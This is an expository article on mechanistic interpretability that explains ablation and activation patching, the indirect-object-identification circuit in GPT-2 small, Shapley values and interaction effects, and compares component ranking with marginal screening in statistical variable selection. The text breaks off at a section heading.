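# Marginal and Joint Importance: Identifying Which Components of a Model Implement a Behavior

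## Circuits, ablation and scores for single components

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. One of its basic tasks is localization, which means finding the parts of a language model that produce a given behavior, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually disable one part at a time, measure how much worse the model gets at the behavior, and select the parts whose removal does the most damage. Statisticians face a very similar problem in regression, where they have to pick the few variables that matter from a long list, and they have worked out in some detail when it is safe to judge each variable on its own.

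### The transformer as a sum of components

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately.

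*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that suits circuit research. Each position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. The model converts the final vector into logits, one number for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

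Because each component's output is a separate term in a sum, a researcher can replace one term and leave the others in place. However, the effects on the model's answer are not necessarily additive. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that includes the output of a head in layer 5, so removing the earlier head can change the later head's output.

A component can be a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a second network has extracted), depending on how finely the researcher chooses to divide the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with a coarse division and then refining it.

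### What a circuit claim asserts

A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that supposedly implements a behavior. The circuit hypothesis is the idea that language models work through small subnetworks of this kind. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) gives three criteria for an ideal circuit: it should perform like the whole model when everything else is disabled, removing it should destroy the behavior, and it should contain nothing superfluous.

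Published claims are often weaker than this. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers typically test only that their set of components is sufficient, and do not claim to have found the smallest such set. It helps to check which of these properties a paper tests, because a set can reproduce the behavior even when the model has a spare mechanism outside it.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

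The most heavily studied circuit claim concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads across 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

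A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads carry out these steps, and they sort the heads into seven groups. In their notation, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, and the "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here "John".

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend back to the first and signal the repeat |
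| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" onto the token after its first appearance |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to signal the same repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
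| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the answer more once the name movers are gone; four of them closely resemble name movers |

This 2022 result (published at a conference in 2023) came from a model that was already small by the standards of the day, but work from 2026 still relies on it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call it the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, largely because its discoverers worked by hand and ablated whole groups of heads as well as single ones.

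The circuit still can't be treated as a known correct answer. Its 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the model's logit difference, and Wang and colleagues report that it fails their hardest tests. They picked the eight backup heads with a 2% effect cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. They also left the MLPs out of the analysis after finding that the model can still do the task without any single MLP after the first layer, although it can't do the task at all without all of the MLPs together.

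### One ablation, step by step

Ablation means replacing a component's output and measuring how the model's answer changes. Here is one for the S-inhibition head 8.6:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, say "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Save the output of head 8.6. No name repeats here, so that output contains no information about a repeat.
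3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the output of head 8.6 with the saved one, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Record the new logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and subtract it from the old one.

The result is the head's score on one prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed this score for every head on 1,000 prompt pairs. Replacing head 8.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.21 on average, more than replacing any other head did. Replacing the negative name mover 10.7 raised it by 1.25, so that head's score is −1.25.

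The logit difference has two advantages over the probability of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that components add to logits in a roughly linear way, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that probability can overlook components that hurt performance. However, the logit difference can rise because the wrong name's logit fell rather than because the right name's logit rose, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

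### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called noising, puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break the behavior. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore it. Both are called activation patching, which older papers also call causal tracing or interchange intervention. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda rescale the result as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

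The two directions give different answers because noising tests whether a component is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, noising flags the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words. Denoising flags only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves the neuron with a random word in place of "Peace". In the real IOI circuit, name mover 9.9 ranks first among the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

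Papers disagree about which direction is standard. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say noising is the current default, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, say that the common automated tools restore clean activations. But two of the papers behind those tools use noising. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) overwrites activations with corrupted ones, and so does the formula in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023). It is therefore worth checking the direction before comparing scores from two papers.

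### Choosing the replacement value

The simplest way to ablate a component is to replace its output with zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They used the mean instead, which removes whatever varies between prompts and keeps whatever stays the same, so the choice of prompts to average over matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, and a mean over IOI sentences would preserve the information they wanted to remove, so they averaged over the three-name sentences.

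Others prefer to substitute the component's actual output on another prompt, as in the steps above. Conmy and colleagues cite the argument that substituting zeros or means pushes the model too far from activations it could produce. A corrupted prompt also lets the researcher choose what to test. If only the landmark in a factual question changes, the experiment identifies components that handle the landmark, not those that handle the language or grammar.

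The drawback is that a different corruption gives a different list of components. With the three-name prompts, induction head 5.5 has the second-highest noising score in the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that all four induction heads fall out of the top 26 if the corrupted prompt just swaps the roles of the two names. A name still repeats in the swapped sentence, so the swap affects the heads that detect repetition much less. Random noise on the input is worse. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name that way, head 0.10 looked harmful, although the earlier evidence indicates that it helps.

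### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each component on each prompt. This is practical for 144 heads, but Kramár and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of components to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let *a* be a component's clean output, *a′* its corrupted output, and *M* the logit difference as a function of that output. The exact change is *M*(*a′*) − *M*(*a*). The estimate is ∇*M*(*a*) · (*a′* − *a*), the slope at the clean run times the change in the component's output.

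The estimate is inaccurate where *M* curves between the two points. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps further down the network, not to the component itself. They correct for it by adding the second-order term ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *δ* is *a′* − *a* and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure the effects of some components exactly and use the errors in those estimates to correct the others. This cut the error of average effects on a fact-completion task by 75% to 79%. Both methods better estimate what one component does alone, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang state that accurate single effects do not guarantee a circuit that works as a set.

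### From scores to a selected set

Méloux and colleagues formalize the usual pipeline, which scores each component on each pair of prompts, averages the scores over the dataset, and then applies a selection rule. The simplest rule ranks the components by average score and cuts the list at a threshold. The thresholds are mostly conventions. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean, while others keep a fixed number of heads. Averaging can also hide how widely a component's score varies between prompts of the same kind, and a small shift in the averages can change which components are selected.

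Finding the components that implement a behavior resembles variable selection in statistics. The usual model relates an outcome *y* to many candidate variables *x*₁, …, *x*ₚ by *y* = *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ + noise, where most of the coefficients *β* are zero, and the task is to find the variables with nonzero coefficients. For example, a researcher might have data on thousands of genes from a few hundred patients and want to find the handful of genes involved in a disease. A quick approach is to correlate each variable with the outcome separately and keep those that rank highest. Statisticians call this marginal screening, and a single-component score is likewise a measure of marginal importance. Interpretability researchers have an advantage, however, because they can intervene on each component, while statisticians often have only observations.

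Either kind of selection can miss real components or include false ones. The IOI circuit illustrates both errors, if we take its list of 26 heads as correct. The top 26 heads in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising ranking include 19 of the circuit's heads and seven others. Some of those seven may be real components that the original study overlooked, but a researcher could not tell from the ranking alone.

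The seven missing heads are both negative name movers, four of the backups, and 9.6, one of the three name movers, which ranks 142nd out of 144. A threshold loose enough to include 9.6 would admit nearly every head in the model. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, would recover 9.6, but as a head that appears to hurt the task. It would still miss backup head 9.0, whose score is −0.02.

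## What a single-component score measures

Name mover 9.6 ranks almost last among GPT-2 small's heads by noising but second by denoising. The two experiments measure different quantities, and neither is faulty. Papers call both quantities "importance", and use the same name for at least three others. The right one depends on what the analyst wants to know, so it is best to choose one before running any experiments.

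### Five kinds of importance

Write *D*(*S*) for the drop in the model's score (say, the logit difference) after ablating every component in a set *S*. For a component A, the candidates are:

| Quantity | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect (noising) | Ablate A in the intact model: *D*(A) | Does the model need A, with everything else working? |
| Addition effect (denoising) | Restore A alone in a fully corrupted model | Can A bring back the behavior without help? |
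| Shapley value | Average the gain from adding A over all sets of other components | What is A's share of the total? |
| Conditional effect | Ablate A after ablating a stated set *S*: *D*(*S* with A) − *D*(*S*) | Does A matter once *S* is gone? |
| Joint effect | Ablate a whole set at once: *D*(*S*) | How much does the behavior depend on this group? |

A researcher who hopes to switch off a behavior by disabling a few heads needs to know the joint effect of disabling them. If they suspect that the model has a spare mechanism, they need to measure its effect with the main mechanism disabled, which is a conditional effect, because the spare may do nothing while the main one works.

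The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, and *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies it to the units of a neural network. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the components in *S* are active, and let *n* be the number of components. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, give the value of component *i* as

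*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|),

where the sum runs over every set *S* that excludes *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) counts the sets of that size. In words, average the gain from adding *i* to sets of each size, then average over the sizes. The smallest set is empty, which resembles denoising, and the largest contains everything else, which resembles noising. The Shapley values of all components add up to the total effect, and no other way of dividing it has this property along with three other standard fairness conditions.

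*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies the definition by giving every attention head a gate that is either 0 or 1 and averaging the improvement from opening it. An exact calculation for 144 heads would involve 2¹⁴⁴ sets, so researchers have to estimate the value from a sample. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use a different average in *Slaying the Hydra*. They draw random sets, ablate each set as a whole, and hold some later components at their original values so that those components cannot compensate.

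### Two toy models

Take a model with two components, A and B, each of which is either active or not. In the OR version, the score is 1 if at least one of them is active and 0 otherwise. Ablating either one alone leaves the score unchanged because the other is still active, while ablating both lowers it by 1. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1. Restoring either component alone in a fully corrupted model raises the score to 1.

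In the AND version, the score is 1 only if both A and B are active. Ablating either one lowers the score by 1. Ablating both also lowers it by only 1, because ablating one already brings it to 0, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Adding one component alone produces 0.

The table also includes a model in which each component simply contributes 0.5.

| Quantity | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
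| Removal effect of A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Addition effect of A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of A after ablating B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Joint effect of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda used the toy OR and AND examples to explain why noising and denoising find different components. They suggest that in a real transformer, a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND, and a head with a backup behaves like an OR.

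In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalized this to three kinds of gate, AND, OR and ADDER, the last of which corresponds to the sum above. Noising fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while denoising fully recovers OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. They therefore run both searches and label each connection by which search finds it: AND if only noising does, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. The labels depend on matching the cut-offs of the two searches, since a mismatch can make an ADDER look like an AND or OR. The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, which is rarely true of an early head.

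The Shapley value is 0.5 in all three columns. It divides the credit fairly, but an analyst can't tell from it whether removing A would break the model or do nothing. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) report three numbers instead of an average: the smallest gain from adding a component in any context, its gain when added alone, and its largest gain. For A, these are 0, 1 and 1 in the OR model, 0, 0 and 1 in the AND model, and all 0.5 in the sum model. They call the smallest gain uniqueness, the gap between the first two numbers redundancy, and the gap between the last two synergy.

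In these toy models, ablating A after B gives the same result as adding A alone, because A and B are the only components. In a model with 144 heads, the two results differ. Measuring the conditional effect involves removing only the set of heads that the researcher names, which leaves most of the model intact.

### From single effects to joint effects

For two components, *D*(A, B) = *D*(A) + *D*(B) + *I*(A, B), where *I* is the interaction. For three, there are three single effects, three pair interactions, and a three-way interaction, which is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the other six terms. The pattern continues for larger sets:

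*D*(*S*) = sum of single effects + sum of pair interactions + sum of three-way interactions + …

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this expansion to show what a conditional effect contains. If a researcher has already ablated A and B, the effect of ablating C is

*D*(C after A and B) = *D*(C) + *I*(A, C) + *I*(B, C) + *I*(A, B, C).

The conditional effect of a component C is its single effect plus every interaction, of any order, that links C to the removed set. The difference between the score with the set ablated and the score with both the set and C ablated gives this sum, but doesn't show which terms are responsible for it. Calculating each term separately is usually impractical. For example, a set of 26 heads has about 67 million interactions.

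Testing components only singly and in pairs can also miss their importance. Suppose the score is 1 as long as at least one of three components is active. Ablating any one or two leaves the score unchanged, so every individual effect and pair interaction is zero. Ablating all three lowers the score by 1, and that entire drop is a three-way interaction. Aghilar and colleagues prove a related result for a model that computes whether the sum of three binary inputs is odd or even. Some standard pair scores are exactly zero for that model, while others are plus or minus ¼ because they spread the three-way effect over the pairs.

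In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". A sensible ending is above 41, so the score is the average logit of the endings above 41 minus the average logit of the rest. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ablated the early MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts where the first year ends in 01. Ablating only MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating only MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, but ablating both MLPs lowered the score by 1.107, so the interaction is +0.216. MLP2's effect therefore rises from 0.517 to 0.733 when MLP1 is already ablated.

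The two MLPs are partly redundant, though much less so than A and B in the OR toy. Other pairs in the same circuit behave more like AND. MLP0's interactions with the next three MLPs are all between −0.29 and −0.39, which fits a chain in which later layers rely on MLP0's output.

An interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the logit difference is 4, ablating either A or B lowers it by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 4. The effects add, so the interaction in logits is zero. If the model chooses between only two answers, the logit differences of 4, 2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 98.2%, 88.1% and 50%. Each single ablation lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and the joint ablation lowers it by 48, so the interaction is +28 points. On this scale the two components look like backups for each other, even though neither responds when the other is ablated.

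### Why noising and denoising differ

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues gave an exact account of the gap between the two scores. They borrowed it from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the treatment is switching from the corrupted prompt *a′* to the clean prompt *a*, and the intermediate variable is a component *M*. Write *Y*(*a*) for the score on the clean prompt, and *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) for the score on the clean prompt with *M*'s output taken from the corrupted one. Then:

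- NIE = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)), the natural indirect effect, which noising measures.
- PIE = *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a′*), the pure indirect effect, which denoising measures.
- INT = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) + *Y*(*a′*), the interaction between *M* and its bypass.

The bypass is the information that travels around *M*. Every component in a transformer has a bypass because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past each layer. A head's bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer. Adding the last two formulas gives NIE = PIE + INT.

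PIE is what *M* contributes while its bypass carries corrupted information. INT is how much that contribution changes when the bypass also carries clean information. Noising measures only their sum, the NIE. In the OR toy example, with B as the bypass, A has a PIE of 1 and an INT of −1, so its NIE is 0. In the AND toy example, the PIE is 0 and the INT is +1. Both patterns appear in the IOI circuit, where name mover 9.9 has a PIE of 2.58 and an INT of −2.28, and induction head 5.5 has a PIE of 0.02 and an INT of 1.06.

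Neither score is therefore a corrected version of the other. Subtracting INT from a noising score removes the bypass's influence, but for a head like 5.5 that influence makes up nearly all of the score.

The names can mislead anyone who goes back to the statistics literature, so the formula is a better guide than the label. Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect (NIE) matches what these papers call the PIE. *Slaying the Hydra* notes this conflict but still uses NIE for noising and PIE for denoising.

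### Signs and the word "redundancy"

INT has the opposite sign to the interaction between the component and its bypass. The OR toy, for example, has an interaction of +1 and an INT of −1. The signs differ because ablating the bypass alone gives *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)), and substituting that into "joint effect minus the sum of the single effects" gives −INT. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also define xINT, which is for the interaction between components ablated together and has the same sign as that interaction. Components that cover for each other can therefore have a negative INT and a positive xINT in the same paper.

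Gong and colleagues subtract the effects of removing each component alone from the effect of removing them together, so backups get a positive score. Aghilar and colleagues instead measure the gain from adding components. Adding both parts of an OR gains 1, while the gains from adding each part alone sum to 2, so redundancy gets a negative score and synergy a positive one.

Two papers use "redundancy" to describe opposite results. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) ablated a group of components in transformers trained to sort. Ablating them together reduced accuracy by 43.8%, 14 times the drop predicted from the individual ablations, and Ye concluded that the components were redundant. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) also concluded that components were redundant, but because ablating them together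 had less effect than the sum of their individual effects. In Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity, the joint effect was 0.74 times that sum for two related features and 0.59 times for three.

Backups would produce Ye's result. Kendiukhov's result means that the features' effects overlap, so ablating the second adds little once the first is gone. If either feature could fully replace the other, ablating only one should have done almost nothing, and the ratio would have been above 1. A chain of dependent features or a measure with a ceiling could produce a ratio below 1.

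### When the interaction term is small

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of INT. Let *δ*_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, *δ*_B the change in its bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream after *M* into the final score. Then

|INT| ≤ ‖*δ*_M‖ · ‖*δ*_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

The last factor is the greatest curvature of Ψ in the region between the four runs. INT is exactly zero if the prompt change leaves either the component or the bypass untouched. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two add up, as they do whenever Ψ is a linear function plus a constant. Transformers contain attention, normalization and MLPs, all of which are curved, so a small INT depends mostly on the changes being small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six IOI heads from their clean outputs to their corrupted ones, INT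 grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The choice of corrupted prompt therefore has a large influence on whether the two scores agree. The table gives the rank correlation between them across all attention heads, where 1 means an identical order:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
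| IOI | Swap the two names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names (pABC) | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names (pABC) | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

These correlations cover every head, including the many that hardly affect the task, so some of the disagreement may concern heads that nobody would select, though not all of it does, as 9.6 shows. High agreement can also be misleading, because it can come from a corruption, like the name swap, that barely disturbs some of the heads an analyst wants to find. INT also combines a component's interactions with everything in the bypass, so positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

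The bound helps explain why some benchmarks make single-component scores look better than they are. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use these compiled models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench benchmark's repository. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

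This follows because Tracr gives each variable in the program a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can interact with its bypass only if some later operation combines the component's output with something else that the corruption changed, for example by comparing two counts. Trained models don't separate variables this way, so a method that scores components one at a time can do very well on compiled programs that lack the problem that makes it fail on GPT-2.

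### Disagreement without interactions

Patching and deletion can give a component different scores even when components don't interact. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for a model in which several components, or carriers, add their contributions to a stream and a linear function reads out the answer. Patching a carrier from a donor input into a receiver input changes the readout by the difference between the carrier's contributions on the two inputs. Deleting the carrier changes the readout by the size of its contribution on the receiver, so either change can be large while the other is small.

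In Khemais's example, the receiver's readout is −1, and its answer flips if the readout rises above 0. Every carrier contributes −0.5 on the receiver and +1 on the donor. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, which takes the readout to +0.5 and flips the answer. Deleting any one adds 0.5, which takes the readout to −0.5 and does not flip the answer. A researcher would therefore call every carrier sufficient after patching but dispensable after deleting.

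With three carriers, deleting all of them takes the readout to +0.5 and flips the answer. The readout is additive throughout, and an interaction appears only if the researcher counts flipped answers. Patching and deletion originally disagreed because patching compares the carrier with its value on another input, while deletion compares it with zero.

Khemais found the same split in a small transformer trained to look up values under two question formats. Copying the output of one first-layer MLP from one format to the other shifted the readout by a median of 1.043 times the full difference and flipped the answer 85% of the time. Editing the weights to remove that MLP's signal still left 57% of the answers correct.

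### Whether a score carries over

Circuit explanations often assume that a head's score would stay about the same if some other head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one head at a time generally can't test this. Suppose head A feeds head B. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output from A's patched output. When the experimenter patches B, A keeps its clean value. Neither patch shows what happens when A is changed and B's output is set independently.

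Let *a* and *b* be the outputs of heads A and B, let *a*₀ be A's clean value, and suppose B recomputes to *ma* + *c*. The term (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*) is then zero in every single-head experiment, because patching A leaves *b* = *ma* + *c* and patching B leaves *a* = *a*₀. Adding any multiple of this term to a proposed mechanism doesn't change its predictions for those experiments, but can greatly change its predictions for patching both heads together. If the mechanism is a cubic polynomial in the two outputs, it has 10 coefficients, and single-head patches can determine only 7, leaving 30% undetermined. With five heads, they leave 40 of 56 undetermined, or 71%.

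Trained networks are less extreme. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always showed some effect from an interaction of this kind. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction's mean-square effect was more than ten times as large when both sites were patched.

Kadu and colleagues then tested one case directly, using an S-inhibition head and a name mover in the IOI circuit. After changing the S-inhibition head, they measured the name mover's effect as the difference between two readings, one with its clean output and one with a replacement output. In the median run, this differed from the original effect by only 2.62% of the effect's typical size. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes in all eight sentence templates. They treat the finding as exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

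The result is compatible with name movers depending heavily on S-inhibition heads. S-inhibition heads influence a name mover by changing its output, which the test held fixed. A given output from this name mover seems to contribute about as much to the answer whichever state the earlier head is in, so for this pair a single-head measurement would have held in either state.

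## When ranking components one at a time finds the whole mechanism

When Kadu and colleagues tested an S-inhibition head and a name mover, measuring the name mover alone was nearly enough. Ranking 144 heads relies on many such measurements at once. Statisticians know exactly when the corresponding ranking works in regression, and small cases are easy to check by hand. Only part of their theory carries over to ablation, where rankings go wrong because of interactions between components rather than correlations between variables.

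### Marginal regression

In matrix form, the regression model from the gene example is *y* = *Xβ* + noise, where each of the *p* columns of *X* holds one gene's activity across *n* patients. The relevant variables, those with nonzero coefficients, form the set S, and the irrelevant ones form the set N.

Marginal screening, also called marginal regression, rescales every column to have mean zero and length one, computes *α*ⱼ = *x*ⱼᵀ*y* for each column *x*ⱼ, and keeps the variables whose |*α*ⱼ| exceeds a threshold. Apart from a common factor, *α*ⱼ is the variable's correlation with the outcome. The calculation takes about *np* steps, so it stays practical with hundreds of thousands of candidates.

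The matrix *C* = *X*ᵀ*X* contains the correlation between every pair of variables. Its block *C*_SS holds the correlations among relevant variables, and *C*_NS holds those between irrelevant and relevant ones. Without noise, the scores are

*α*_S = *C*_SS *β*_S for the relevant variables, and

*α*_N = *C*_NS *β*_S for the irrelevant ones.

A relevant variable's score is its own coefficient plus, for every other relevant variable, that variable's coefficient times the correlation between the two. An irrelevant variable has no coefficient of its own, so its score is only the sum of these products. A relevant variable can therefore score zero if the products cancel its coefficient, and an irrelevant one can score high if it correlates with a relevant variable.

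### Keeping every relevant variable

A researcher might only want a shortlist that includes every relevant variable, even if it also includes many irrelevant ones. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, called this property sure screening and proved that marginal ranking can have it. Their method, sure independence screening, ranks variables by |*α*ⱼ| and keeps fewer than *n* of them, for example *n*/log *n*, which is 37 genes with 200 patients.

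The proof assumes four conditions:

1. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with a power of *n*, but no faster.
2. The noise is normal, and the variables have a well-behaved joint distribution, such as a multivariate normal.
3. Every relevant variable has a coefficient of at least *c*₂/*n*^*κ* in size, and its covariance with the outcome is at least a fixed fraction *c*₃ of that coefficient.
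4. The variables are not too strongly correlated overall. Formally, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix grows no faster than *n*^*τ*.

If 2*κ* + *τ* < 1, the probability of losing a relevant variable shrinks almost exponentially in *n*^(1−2*κ*). The third condition matters most here because it assumes that every relevant variable has a minimum marginal correlation with the outcome, which rules out cases where the contributions of other variables cancel a relevant variable's coefficient. A researcher can't check this condition directly without knowing which variables are relevant.

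Fan and Lv also simulated what happens when the condition fails. Their outcome was 5*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + 5*x*₃ − 10.6*x*₄ plus noise, and *x*₄ had a correlation of 0.71 with every other variable. *x*₄ has the largest coefficient in absolute value, but the first three variables contribute 3 × 5 × 0.71 = 10.6 to its score, which exactly cancels that coefficient. With 1,000 candidate variables and 20, 50 or 70 observations, sure independence screening never kept all four relevant variables.

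With 100 candidates and 70 observations it succeeded 74% of the time, but it kept about 70 of the 100 variables, so *x*₄ would usually have been kept by chance. An iterative version, which screens the remaining variables again after subtracting what the selected ones explain, found all four every time.

The method can still be useful for prediction. Fan and Lv applied it to 7,129 genes from 38 leukemia patients, then used a second method to narrow the genes it kept to 16. The resulting classifier made one mistake on 34 new patients. This doesn't show that the 16 include every relevant gene, since a classifier can predict well using only some of a group of correlated genes. A year later, in their review *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), they warned that the tests biologists commonly used to pick genes were a form of marginal ranking and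 could miss important ones.

*Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still gives this limitation as the reason to look for better rankings. *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2026) combines marginal screening with a search among variables that correlate with the high-scoring ones. It proves sure screening for one version of the method, but again under conditions, including one on how well the correlated proxies cover the relevant variables.

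### Finding exactly the relevant variables

It is harder to make the top of the ranking contain all the relevant variables and nothing else. Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2018), in *Revisiting Marginal Regression*, give the exact requirement, which they label Condition F:

max |*C*_NS *β*_S| < min |*C*_SS *β*_S|.

The left side is the highest score of any irrelevant variable, and the right side is the lowest score of any relevant one. If the condition holds and there is no noise, any threshold between them separates the two sets. If it fails, some irrelevant variable scores at least as high as some relevant one, so any threshold that includes the relevant variable also includes the irrelevant one. Condition F is therefore necessary and sufficient for a threshold to separate the sets when there is no noise.

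This is stricter than sure screening, which allows irrelevant variables to outrank relevant ones as long as the shortlist includes every relevant one.

When scores are noisy, there must be a gap between the scores of components in the mechanism and the scores of the rest. Genovese and colleagues show that a gap of 2*σ*√(2 log *p*) is enough in large samples, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in each score and *p* is the number of candidates. This is about 6.3*σ* for 144 candidates and 10.5*σ* for a million, so the required gap grows slowly as candidates are added.

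The researcher also has to know how many variables to keep. Genovese and colleagues estimate this by adding variables in rank order and finding the last one that noticeably improves the fit. The estimate is reliable if each relevant variable explains enough of the outcome beyond what the other relevant variables explain.

### How often relevant variables cancel

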